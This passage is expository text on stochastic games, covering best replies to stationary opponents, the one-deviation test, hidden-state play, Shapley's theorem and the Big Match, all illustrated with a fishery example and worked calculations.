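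Players may want to know how the others behave even if they don't intend to punish anyone, because their own best reply depends on it. If player 2 restrains in D with probability $y$, and player 1 always restrains there, the stock recovers in a fraction $y/2$ of depleted seasons. Player 1 can estimate $y$ by doubling the observed fraction. But if player 1 always overfishes in D, the stock never recovers, and player 1 can't learn anything about $y$ from the stock or from their own payoffs.

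### Correlated stationary strategies

In the profiles above, players randomise independently. A correlated stationary strategy instead assigns each state a probability distribution over joint actions, and players use a shared signal to draw one of these actions each time the game is in that state. Daskalakis and colleagues call such a strategy a product policy if the distribution in each state can be split into independent distributions, one for each player.

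Not every distribution can be split like this. Suppose that in D the players use a shared fair coin toss to decide whether both restrain or both overfish. To match this by randomising independently, restraining with probabilities $x$ and $y$, they would need the probability that only player 1 restrains, $x(1-y)$, to be 0. Then either $x = 0$, and they never both restrain, or $y = 1$, and they never both overfish.

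In D, this difference changes the stock's chance of recovery. With the shared coin, the players restrain together half the time, and the stock recovers with probability $\tfrac14$. With two separate coins, the probability is $\tfrac18$. Each player restrains equally often in both cases and expects the same payoff of $\tfrac12$ this season. If both always restrain in H and $\gamma = 0.9$, a depleted stock is worth 22.31 to each player with the shared coin and 18.24 with separate ones. In H, correlation doesn't affect the stock's chance of survival, because each player's restraint adds one half to that chance whatever the other does.

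The signal can be public or private. Nowak's *N–Person Stochastic Games* uses a public signal. All players see a new random number between 0 and 1 at the start of each round, and a stationary strategy may use the current state and the latest number. Such a strategy is an ordinary stationary strategy in a larger game whose state includes the number.

If a public signal picks the joint action, players know what the others are about to do, but private signals can leave them unsure. Suppose a device picks (R, R), (R, O) or (O, R) with probability one third each and shows each player only their own action. A player told to restrain knows that the other is equally likely to restrain or overfish, while one told to overfish knows that the other will restrain.

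Signals also differ in how often they arrive. Neyman uses "sunspot" for a public signal that players receive once, before play begins, and "correlated" for private signals that they receive once. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, players receive private signals in every round. A correlated stationary strategy needs a new signal each round, because a player who relies on a single early signal has to remember it.

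### When the state is hidden

Suppose the fishery players cannot see the stock. They must not see their payoffs during play either, because a player who restrains and gets 0 would know that the stock is depleted. Instead, each season each player gets a private sonar reading that is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the other player's reading.

If the stock is equally likely to be healthy or depleted and player 1's reading is "depleted", player 1 should assign probability 0.8 to the stock being depleted. But player 2's action depends on player 2's reading, so player 1 also needs a belief about that reading. Given player 1's reading, player 2's reading is "depleted" with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

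Actions now also carry information about the stock. Suppose player 2 restrains after a "healthy" reading and overfishes after a "depleted" one. If player 1 sees player 2 restrain, player 1 can infer that the two readings disagreed, and the probability that the stock was depleted returns to one half.

In later seasons, player 2 acts on all its readings and on what it has inferred from player 1's behaviour. Player 1 therefore needs beliefs about player 2's beliefs, which include beliefs about player 1's, and so on. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) models agents that hold such beliefs about one another as well as about the environment. According to Garrido-Merchán, no finite summary of the past is sufficient in general. A single decision maker's problem is easier because a probability distribution over the hidden states is enough.

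Several players can also treat such a distribution as the state if all their information is public, because they then share the same belief. The new game has infinitely many states because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) pairs a hidden-state game with a fully observed game whose starting state contains the initial belief.

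Players can lower their payoffs by treating the latest reading as if it were the state. If both players can see the stock, "restrain in H, and overfish in D" is worth 30 to each of them from H when $\gamma = 0.9$. If both apply the same rule to their latest readings, each mistakenly overfishes a healthy stock one season in five, and the value falls to 15.92. Players who know that the stock started healthy and that nobody has overfished since can be certain that it is still healthy, whatever the sonar shows, so they still get 30 if they ignore the readings and restrain.

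Whether players should use their private signals can depend on the penalty for acting differently. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two rescuers look for a victim who is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Each has a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8. They score 10 if both choose the correct door, −10 if both choose the wrong one, and a penalty $c$ if they choose different doors. If both follow their signals, their expected score is $6 + 0.32c$. This is 5.36 when $c = -2$ but −0.4 when $c = -20$. In the second case they do better to ignore their signals and agree on a door in advance, for an expected score of 0.

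In some problems, even the best rule based on the latest signal performs badly. Suppose a school of fish starts in the northern of two bays. A crew that goes to the right bay earns 1 and scares the fish into the other one. A crew that goes to the wrong bay loses 1, and the fish stay where they are. The view from the harbour is the same every morning. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a crew that remembers where it went last can alternate between the bays and earn a discounted total of 10. A crew that chooses by the view alone gets −8 if it always goes north and averages 0 if it tosses a fair coin. Its best strategy is to go north with probability about 0.53, which earns about 0.03 on average. If it could see the fish, a pure stationary strategy would earn 10.

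The example agrees with the general point in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) that, when the state is hidden, memory may help a great deal and the best rule without memory may have to randomise. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) nevertheless presents a method for finding rules that use only the current observation and the round number, because strategies based on full histories or beliefs quickly become impractical to compute. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) states that the best rule without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best one with it, but reports a gap of at most 20% in 60% of its test problems.

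## Best replies to stationary opponents

When every player but one plays a stationary strategy, the remaining player faces an ordinary MDP, and solving it gives that player's best reply. Littman's objection to the MDP view of other agents therefore does not apply when those agents behave in a fixed way.

### Averaging out the other players

Fix a player $i$ and a stationary strategy $\pi_j$ for every other player $j$. Write $a_{-i}$ for a list of the others' actions. In state $s$, the others play this list with probability

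$$\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) = \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s).$$

Player $i$'s MDP has the states and discount factor of the game and player $i$'s own action sets. Its payoffs and transition probabilities are averages over what the others might do:

$$\bar r_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

$$\bar p_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

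To see that this is an MDP, suppose player $i$ has observed a history ending in $s$ and chooses $a_i$. The other players' actions depend on the history only through $s$ and are drawn independently of $a_i$. Player $i$'s expected reward this round is therefore $\bar r_i(s,a_i)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $\bar p_i(s' \mid s,a_i)$, regardless of the earlier history.

Suppose player 2 in the fishery restrains with probability $y$ in H and $z$ in D. Player 1's MDP is then:

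| Player 1's action | Expected payoff in H | Probability that H follows H | Expected payoff in D | Probability that H follows D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | $1 + 2y$ | $(1+y)/2$ | 0 | $z/2$ |
| O | $2 + 2y$ | $y/2$ | 1 | 0 |

The averages leave out the link between player 1's payoff and the stock's survival. If $y = \tfrac12$ and player 1 restrains in H, player 1 gets either 3 and a stock that is certain to survive, or 1 and a stock that may collapse. The MDP contains only the expected payoff of 2 and the survival probability of $\tfrac34$. As with payoffs that depend on the next state, this omission doesn't matter, because players care only about expected totals.

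### A pure stationary best reply

By Blackwell's theorem, player $i$'s MDP has an optimal strategy that is pure and stationary, so player $i$ has a pure stationary best reply to stationary opponents. Zhu and Lin (2025) derive the result this way in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*.

A player in a Markov game can also see the others' past actions, which are not part of the MDP. But once the current state is known, stationary opponents' new actions do not depend on their past ones, so a player facing them loses nothing by ignoring history. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, can therefore define a stationary equilibrium by checking only deviations to other stationary strategies, because also checking strategies with memory would not change which profiles qualify.

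A fishery player thus has only four candidate strategies to compare. The table gives player 1's values in H and D against two opponents, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 always overfishes | Player 2 always restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain in both states | 1.82 and 0 | **30 and 24.55** |
| Restrain in H, overfish in D | 10 and 10 | 30 and 10 |
| Overfish in H, restrain in D | 2 and 0 | 22 and 18 |
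| Overfish in both states | **11 and 10** | 15.45 and 10 |

The Bellman equation gives the same answers without a full comparison. If player 2 always overfishes, then $y = z = 0$, and the equations are

$$V(H) = \max\big\{\,1 + 0.9\big[\tfrac12 V(H) + \tfrac12 V(D)\big],\;\; 2 + 0.9\,V(D)\,\big\},$$

$$V(D) = \max\big\{\,0 + 0.9\,V(D),\;\; 1 + 0.9\,V(D)\,\big\},$$

with restraint first in each pair. In D, player 1 cannot bring the stock back alone, so overfishing is better and $V(D) = 10$. In H, overfishing is then worth $2 + 9 = 11$. Restraining for one season and overfishing afterwards is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10.5 = 10.45$, so the even chance of saving the stock is not worth the sacrifice.

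If player 2 always restrains, then $y = z = 1$, and the equations become

$$V(H) = \max\big\{\,3 + 0.9\,V(H),\;\; 4 + 0.9\big[\tfrac12 V(H) + \tfrac12 V(D)\big]\,\big\},$$

$$V(D) = \max\big\{\,0 + 0.9\big[\tfrac12 V(H) + \tfrac12 V(D)\big],\;\; 1 + 0.9\,V(D)\,\big\}.$$

The values 30 in H and 24.55 in D solve the equations. Overfishing once in H and restraining from then on is worth $4 + 0.45 \times 54.55 = 28.55$, which is less than 30. Overfishing once in D and restraining from then on is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 24.55 = 23.09$, which is less than 24.55.

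A player can reply optimally without randomising, even when the opponent randomises. If player 2 chooses an action by tossing a fair coin every season in both states, player 1's best reply is to restrain in H and overfish in D, with values of 13.08 in H and 10 in D.

### The one-deviation test

These calculations show only that player 1 cannot gain by changing one action in one season, but that is enough to rule out a gain from any other strategy, however complex.

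Suppose player $i$ follows a stationary strategy with values $V(s)$ against the others' fixed strategies. If player $i$ instead plays $a_i$ once in state $s$ and then returns to the strategy, the total changes by

$$G(s,a_i) = \bar r_i(s,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar p_i(s' \mid s,a_i)\, V(s') - V(s).$$

In reinforcement learning, $G(s,a_i)$ is called the advantage of $a_i$ in $s$. By the one-deviation test, if $G(s,a_i) \le 0$ for every state and action, the strategy is a best reply among all strategies, including those with memory. The converse also holds, because if $G(s,a_i) > 0$, playing $a_i$ in $s$ is a profitable deviation.

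For the proof, let $\sigma$ be any other strategy for player $i$, which may use the whole history. Given the history up to round $t$ and player $i$'s action $a_{i,t}$, the expected value of

$$r_i(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

is $G(s_t,a_{i,t})$. Multiply by $\gamma^t$ and add up the first $T$ rounds. The term $\gamma^{t+1}V(s_{t+1})$ appears with a plus sign in round $t$ and a minus sign in round $t+1$, so all these terms cancel except the first and the last:

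$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sum_{t<T} \gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \gamma^T\, \mathbb{E}_\sigma[V(s_T)] - V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sum_{t<T} \gamma^t\, G(s_t,a_{i,t})\Big].$$

Now let $T$ grow. The values are bounded, so $\gamma^T\, \mathbb{E}_\sigma[V(s_T)]$ goes to zero, and what remains is

$$V^\sigma(s_0) - V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, G(s_t,a_{i,t})\Big].$$

If no $G$ is positive, the right-hand side cannot be positive either, so $\sigma$ is no improvement.

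The last equation also gives the amount a player gains by switching. Suppose player 2 always restrains and player 1 overfishes in both states, so that player 1's values in the two states are 15.45 and 10. Restraining for a single season would gain player 1 about 1.45 in either state. Restraining forever collects that gain every season, and the discount weights add up to 10, so the total gain is 14.55, which is the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table.

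Jin and colleagues prove a version for approximate best replies. If no single-round change gains more than $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, no strategy gains more than $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a player can guarantee a total within 1 of the best by ruling out single-round gains above 0.1. The lone overfisher example shows that this factor of ten cannot be improved in general.

The test also shows when a best reply can randomise. The actions a strategy uses have an average advantage of zero in each state, because $V(s)$ is the average of their values. So if no action has a positive advantage, every action the strategy uses must have an advantage of zero. Etesami states this as a necessary and sufficient condition for a stationary best reply. For example, suppose player 2 always restrains in H but restrains in D with probability $\tfrac19$. Player 1's best choice in H is to restrain, which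 gives a value of 30. In D, overfishing is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, and restraint is worth $0.9\big[\tfrac1{18} \times 30 + \tfrac{17}{18} \times 10\big] = 10$. Any mixture of the two in D is therefore a best reply, with the same value as either action alone. If player 2 restrains slightly more often in D, restraint becomes player 1's only best choice there.

### What discounting contributes

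The proof needs discounting to make the leftover term $\gamma^T\, \mathbb{E}_\sigma[V(s_T)]$ go to 0. Ray (2006), in *An Infinite Extensive Form*, gives a one-person game in which the test fails because the distant future matters too much. The person chooses $a$ or $b$ in every round, and receives 1 for choosing $a$ infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing $b$ earns 0. Changing one choice, or any finite number of choices, to $a$ does not help, yet always choosing $a$ earns 1.

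With discounting, a player who can improve on a strategy can do so by changing it in only finitely many periods. In the fishery with $\gamma = 0.9$, play after the first 36 seasons can alter a player's total by at most $40 \times 0.9^{36} \approx 0.90$. A strategy that gains 1 over the original therefore still gains something if the player returns to the original after 36 seasons.

*Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining* (Manea, 2016) builds a proof on this idea. If no single change is profitable, restoring the original action in the last altered round of the shortened deviation cannot lower the total. The same is then true of each earlier round, back to the start. This returns the player to the original strategy without any loss, which contradicts the assumption that the deviation was an improvement.

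This argument does not require stationary opponents, but if they use memory, one has to check for profitable changes after every history instead of in every state. The principle comes from the study of single decision makers. Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* credits it to a 1965 paper by Blackwell.

### Opponents with memory

Suppose player 2 restrains in the first season and then switches action every season. The state of the stock no longer determines what player 2 will do, so averaging over player 2's actions in H and D does not give an MDP on those two states. The state must also include player 2's last action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, player 1's best reply is then:

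| Stock | Player 2 is about to restrain | Player 2 is about to overfish |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | overfish (value 13.76) | restrain (value 11.69) |
| Depleted | overfish (value 10) | overfish (value 10) |

In H, restraint lowers player 1's payoff by 1 and raises the probability that the stock survives by one half. Restraint is worthwhile only if a healthy stock will be worth at least 2.22 more than a depleted one next season. The difference is 3.76 if player 2 will restrain next season but only 1.69 if player 2 will overfish. Player 1 should therefore restrain in H only when player 2 is due to restrain next season. This strategy earns 13.76 from the start, while a strategy that ignores player 2's last action earns at most 13.45.

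Zhu and Lin prove the general result that if the opponents' strategies depend only on the current state and the last $K$ rounds, some pure best reply does too. If the opponents' strategies depend on different numbers of past rounds, $K$ is the largest of those numbers. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* proves a corresponding result for play that continues from any given history.

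 That 2026 paper treats each possible content of the opponents' memory as one state of a finite MDP.

An opponent's memory may also be hidden. Suppose player 2 secretly tosses a coin before play starts to decide whether to always restrain or always overfish. From H, the best of player 1's four pure stationary strategies is to restrain in H and overfish in D, which is worth 20 on average. Player 1 does better by restraining in the first season, observing player 2's action, and then playing the best reply to the strategy it reveals. This is worth $\tfrac12 \times 30 + \tfrac12 \times 10.45 \approx 20.23$.

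One season is enough here because the two possible strategies never prescribe the same action. If both randomise, evidence about which one player 2 is using builds up gradually over the whole history. Zhu and Lin show that the best reply to a secret draw of this kind may need more memory than any strategy in the draw, and that it is hard to compute. The problem arises in policy-space response oracles, a method that trains best replies to random mixtures of earlier strategies. According to *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), the secret draw formally makes the problem partially observed, but a player who remembers the whole history can use it as the state.

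### Opponents who are learning

If the other players are learning, their strategies change, which changes the averaged payoffs and transition probabilities. Player $i$ then has no fixed MDP to solve. Garrido-Merchán describes this as a Bellman equation whose solution changes while the player tries to find it, and points out that the usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning no longer applies.

Suppose player 2 restrains with the same probability $y$ in both states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, player 1's best reply is to overfish in both states if $y$ is below about 0.41, to restrain only in H if $y$ is between 0.41 and 0.57, and to restrain in both states if $y$ is higher. If player 2 learns and $y$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as a result, player 1's best reply changes twice.

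Past data can also mislead. If player 2 restrains for 100 seasons and then always overfishes, a player 1 who estimates $y$ from the average of all past seasons needs another 146 seasons before the estimate falls below 0.41. Giving more weight to recent seasons shortens the delay but makes the estimate noisier. If player 2 is also learning, player 1's response changes the problem player 2 faces.

One remedy, used in one of Etesami's algorithms, is for all players to keep their strategies fixed while they collect data and then update them together, so each player faces a fixed MDP between updates. In the other algorithm, players update after every round, so the analysis must account for the changing strategies.

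*Rationality* is a common requirement for learning methods. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) defines it as approaching a best reply whenever the opponent's strategy converges. The definition does not constrain the learner if the opponent's strategy never converges.

Even when learning converges, its early stages can determine the outcome. In a one-shot game from Garrido-Merchán, two players with identical payoffs each choose one of three actions. Each gets 10 if both choose the first, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. If one chooses the first and the other the second, each gets −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. Against a partner who is still trying all three actions equally often, the average payoff is −3.33 for the first action, −4.67 for the second and 1.33 for the third. Two independent Q-learners that start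 from such estimates end up choosing the third action and getting 4 each, although they would get 10 each if both chose the first.

### Best replies and optimal strategies

Unlike an optimal strategy in an MDP, a best reply is optimal only against particular opponents. In the fishery, overfishing everywhere is the best reply to a player who always overfishes, but against one who always restrains, it earns 15.45 from H, while restraining everywhere earns 30. Restraining everywhere is the best reply to that player but earns only 1.82 against the one who always overfishes. No strategy is best against both from H, because the only best reply there to constant overfishing is to overfish, and the only best reply to constant restraint is to restrain. For this reason, as Yorulmaz and colleagues put it, an equilibrium has to replace an optimum.

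A best reply may also do badly if the opponent changes strategy. Suppose two players repeat matching pennies with $\gamma = 0.9$ and Column always shows heads. Row's best reply is to show heads every time, for a discounted total of 10. If Column switches to tails for good and Row does not react, Row's total counted from the switch is −10, the worst possible. Tossing a fair coin every round would give Row an expected total of 0 whatever Column did.

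## Zero-sum games: value and stationary optimal strategies

In matching pennies, a player who chooses by flipping a fair coin guarantees the same expected payoff whatever the opponent does. Shapley's 1953 theorem extends this kind of guarantee to every zero-sum Markov game with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1.

Let $r(s,a,b)$ be player 1's payoff when player 1 plays $a$ and player 2 plays $b$ in state $s$, so that player 2 receives $-r(s,a,b)$. The game has the value $v(s)$ from state $s$ if player 1 has a strategy that earns an expected discounted total of at least $v(s)$ whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has a strategy that holds player 1 to at most $v(s)$ whatever player 1 does. Strategies with these guarantees are optimal. Write $\operatorname{val}$ for the value of a matrix game. Shapley proved that $v(s)$ exists for every state, that these numbers are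 the only solution of

$$v(s) = \operatorname*{val}_{a,b}\Big[\, r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a,b)\, v(s') \Big],$$

and that both players have optimal strategies that are stationary.

### Proof of Shapley's theorem

The proof replaces the infinite game with one matrix game for each state. Take any guess $f(s)$ at the values, and suppose that play ended after the current round, with player 2 then paying player 1 a final amount $\gamma f(s')$ that depends on the next state $s'$. In state $s$, the players would face a one-shot game with the matrix

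$$M_f(s)[a,b] = r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a,b)\, f(s').$$

By the minimax theorem, this matrix game has a value, which serves as a new guess for state $s$. The rule that turns the old guess into the new one is the Shapley operator $\Psi$. Here it is next to the Bellman operator $B$ of an MDP:

$$(\Psi f)(s) = \operatorname*{val}_{a,b}\Big[\, r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a,b)\, f(s') \Big],$$

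$$(B f)(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s') \Big].$$

$\Psi$ differs from $B$ only in replacing the maximum over actions with the value of a matrix game. Renault (2019) notes in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* that if player 2 has nothing to decide, each matrix has a single column. Its value is then its largest entry, so $\Psi$ reduces to $B$.

The Shapley operator also shrinks distances by the factor $\gamma$. Suppose corresponding entries of two matrices differ by at most $d$. If Player 1 uses an optimal mixed action for the first matrix in the second, the action earns at most $d$ less against any column, so the second value is at least the first minus $d$. The same argument works with the matrices swapped, so the two values differ by at most $d$. If two guesses $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, their averages over the next state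 also differ by at most $d$. Corresponding entries of $M_f(s)$ and $M_g(s)$ therefore differ by at most $\gamma d$, and so do the values of the two matrices. As with the Bellman operator, $\Psi$ therefore has exactly one fixed point $v$, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess.

So far, $v$ is only the solution of an equation. To connect it with the game, let $x(s)$ be an optimal mixed action for player 1 in the matrix game $M_v(s)$. Playing $x(s)$ whenever the state is $s$ is a stationary strategy. Let player 2 use any strategy at all, with any amount of memory. After a history $h_t$ that ends in state $s_t$, player 2 chooses some mixed action without seeing player 1's draw. Since $x(s_t)$ guarantees the value of the matrix game against every mixed action,

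$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t) + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) \;\big|\; h_t \big] \ge v(s_t).$$

Multiply by $\gamma^t$, take expectations and add up the first $T$ rounds. As in the proof of the one-deviation test, the terms with $v$ cancel except for the first and the last:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t<T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big] + \gamma^T\, \mathbb{E}[v(s_T)] \ge v(s_0).$$

The last term on the left goes to zero as $T$ grows, so player 1's expected total is at least $v(s_0)$. If player 2 instead plays an optimal mixed action of $M_v(s)$ in every state, the same steps with the inequalities reversed show that this expected total is at most $v(s_0)$. This proves the theorem.

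According to Kalogiannis, Shapley handled the last step slightly differently. He ended play after a fixed number of rounds and added the expected value of the next state to the final payoff. The stationary strategy guarantees $v(s_0)$ in full in this shortened game, and the difference from the original game goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

Sorin shows that if the mixed action in each state falls short of its matrix game's value by at most $\varepsilon$, the stationary strategy that plays these actions falls short of the discounted game's value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.01 in every state leads to a shortfall of at most 0.1.

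Because the equation has only one solution, any guess that satisfies it must be right. In the zero-sum fishery, where each player's payoff is their old payoff minus the other's, neither player has an advantage, so one might guess that $v = 0$ in both states. The matrices are then just the stage payoffs:

$$M_0(H) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -3 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_0(D) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

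with restraint first. In both, overfishing is better for each player whatever the other does, and both have the value 0. The guess is correct, and always overfishing is optimal for both players.

A player who uses an optimal strategy doesn't need to know or predict the opponent's strategy. Any optimal strategy for player 1 and any optimal strategy for player 2 together form a Nash equilibrium, so the players don't need to coordinate on an equilibrium.

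### A game that requires mixing

In a variant of matching pennies, Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and nothing if they differ. The players play again only if both coins show heads.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, play again | 0, stop |
| **Row: tails** | 0, stop | 1, stop |

Let $\gamma = \tfrac12$. Stopping leads to an absorbing state that pays 0, so there is only one state in which the players have anything to decide. If $v$ is the value there, the matrix in Shapley's equation is

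$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 + v/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If Row shows heads with probability $x$, Row expects $x(1+v/2)$ against heads and $1-x$ against tails. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $x = 1/(2+v/2)$. The value of the matrix game is then $1-x$, and Shapley's equation becomes

$$v = \frac{1+v/2}{2+v/2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad v^2 + 3v - 2 = 0.$$

Row's payoffs are never negative, so $v$ is the positive root, $(\sqrt{17}-3)/2 \approx 0.5616$. Row shows heads with probability about 0.438, and by symmetry Column does too.

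Row needs to randomise. If Row uses a pure strategy, Column can work out Row's first coin, show the opposite one and end the game without losing anything. Memory does not help, since Row has nothing to remember in the first round. So no pure strategy guarantees Row more than 0, whereas an MDP always has an optimal pure stationary strategy.

Row's optimal strategy is cautious. If Column always shows heads, Row could win 1 every round by always showing heads too, for a discounted total of 2. The optimal strategy earns only 0.5616 against this opponent, but always showing heads earns Row nothing if Column switches to tails.

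Value iteration from a guess of 0 gives:

| Pass | Estimate of $v$ | Probability of heads in the matrix game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5556 | 0.4444 |
| 3 | 0.5610 | 0.4390 |
| 4 | 0.5615 | 0.4385 |

The estimate after pass $n$ is also the value of the game if play lasts at most $n$ rounds, and the probability in that table row is the one Row should use with $n$ rounds left.

Since $\gamma = \tfrac12$, the proof guarantees that each pass at least halves the error. The error actually falls by a factor of about ten, because both coins show heads less than a fifth of the time under near-optimal play, so the estimate of future value has little weight in the calculation.

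Row also loses little by stopping the computation early. If Row stops after the second pass and shows heads with probability 0.4444 in every round of the infinite game, Column's best reply is to show tails every time. Row then expects 0.5556, which is 0.006 below the value of the game.

### Irrational values

The payoffs, probabilities and discount factor in this game are all rational, but its value contains $\sqrt{17}$. This cannot happen in an MDP with rational data. It happens here because the equation again contains a product of two unknowns, $v$ and Row's probability of heads, which makes it quadratic.

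Whether the value is rational can depend on the discount factor. In an example from Renault, the players receive 0 and play again if they choose the top row and the left column. Otherwise, play enters an absorbing state, which pays player 1 either 0 or 1 in every round, starting with the current one:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1^* \\ 1^* & 0^* \end{pmatrix}.$$

The asterisk marks a payoff that lasts forever. With normalised totals, the value $v$ must equal the value of the matrix with $\gamma v$ in the top left corner, 0 in the bottom right and 1 in the other two cells. This gives $v = 1/(2-\gamma v)$, and the solution is

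$$v = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1-\gamma}}.$$

At $\gamma = \tfrac34$ the value is $\tfrac23$, but at $\gamma = \tfrac12$ it is $2 - \sqrt2 \approx 0.586$.

Because values can be irrational, Federgruen (1980), in *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games*, turned to approximation methods based on value iteration.

### Why turn-based games need no mixing

In a turn-based game, at most one player has a choice in each state, so every matrix in Shapley's equation has a single row or a single column. Player 1 picks the largest entry of a column, and player 2 picks the smallest entry of a row. These choices are pure actions, so both players have pure stationary optimal strategies.

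The order of moves can greatly change the value of a game. In the matching game, if Column saw Row's coin before choosing, Row would get nothing. If Row saw Column's coin first, Row could always match it, so Column would show tails to end the game at once, and Row would win 1. With simultaneous moves, the value is 0.5616.

The turn-based fishery, in which player 1 chooses in H, player 2 chooses in D and the other must restrain, shows how the states interact. With the zero-sum payoffs, Shapley's equations are

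$$v(H) = \max\big\{\,\gamma\, v(H),\;\; 3 + \gamma\big[\tfrac12 v(H) + \tfrac12 v(D)\big]\,\big\},$$

$$v(D) = \min\big\{\,\gamma\big[\tfrac12 v(H) + \tfrac12 v(D)\big],\;\; -1 + \gamma\, v(D)\,\big\},$$

with restraint first in each pair. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the solution is $v(H) = 0$ and $v(D) = -10$. Player 2 overfishes in D and gains 1 every season. Player 1 could gain 3 immediately by overfishing in H, but restrains because a collapse would give player 2 control for good. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$, control of a depleted stock is worth only 2, and player 1 does better to overfish, which makes $v(H)$ about 3.33. Player 1's optimal action in H changes at $\gamma = \tfrac67$. Above that, restraint is best however patient the players are.

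### The Big Match and what discounting contributes

The proof could ignore the term $\gamma^T\, \mathbb{E}[v(s_T)]$ because discounting sends it to zero. If players care about their long-run average payoff instead, that step is not available, and the conclusion can fail. The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. In each round, player 1 chooses to continue or stop, and player 2 chooses left or right. The table gives player 1's payoffs.

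| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 0, play again | 1, play again |
| **Stop** | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |

Player 1 wants to stop when player 2 chooses left and to continue when player 2 chooses right. Player 1 can stop only once, so stopping at the wrong time cannot be undone.

With discounting and normalised totals, the value is $\tfrac12$ for every discount factor. Player 2 can hold player 1 to $\tfrac12$ by tossing a fair coin each round, because player 1 then expects $\tfrac12$ in every round whether or not the game has stopped. Player 1 can secure $\tfrac12$ by stopping in each round with probability

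$$q = \frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

To check this, put the value $\tfrac12$ into the matrix in Shapley's equation:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \gamma/2 & 1-\gamma/2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Stopping with probability $q$ gives $(1-q)\gamma/2 + q$ against left and $(1-q)(1-\gamma/2)$ against right. Both equal $\tfrac12$ when $q = (1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$. Neyman (2026) does this calculation for a family of games that includes the Big Match in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*.

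Player 1 stops with probability $1/11$ in each round when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $1/101$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. In both cases, half of the total discounted weight falls before the stopping round on average. Player 1 collects 1 per round before the stopping round and 0 from then on if player 2 always chooses right, and 0 before and 1 from then on if player 2 always chooses left.

When only the long-run average matters, no stationary strategy guarantees player 1 more than 0. If player 1 stops with the same positive probability every round, player 2 can always choose right. Player 1 then eventually stops and averages 0, because the finitely many rounds before stopping don't affect the average. If player 1 never stops, player 2 can always choose left, and player 1 again averages 0. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the optimal strategies for the discounted game approach "never stop", although each of them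 guarantees $\tfrac12$ at its own discount factor.

The same problem arises for $\gamma < 1$ if player 1 misjudges the discount factor. The strategy that stops with probability $1/11$ is optimal for $\gamma = 0.9$, but it guarantees only about 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.999$.

Markov strategies do no better in the long run. Suppose player 1's stopping probability depends only on the round number. Player 2 can find a round after which player 1 is very unlikely to stop for the first time, then play right until that round and left afterwards. Player 1 either stops early and gets 0 forever, or almost certainly never stops and gets 0 in every round after player 2 switches to left.

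### Strategies that watch the opponent

In 1968, Blackwell and Ferguson showed that player 1 can use player 2's past actions to guarantee a long-run average as close to $\tfrac12$ as desired. In a version that Renault proves in full, player 1 keeps a counter that starts at, for example, 9. It goes up by 1 whenever player 2 chooses right and down by 1 whenever player 2 chooses left. When the counter is at $k$, player 1 stops with probability $1/(k+1)^2$.

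The formula balances the two risks. Count an unfinished game as worth $\tfrac12$, and let

$$g(k) = \frac{k}{2(k+1)}$$

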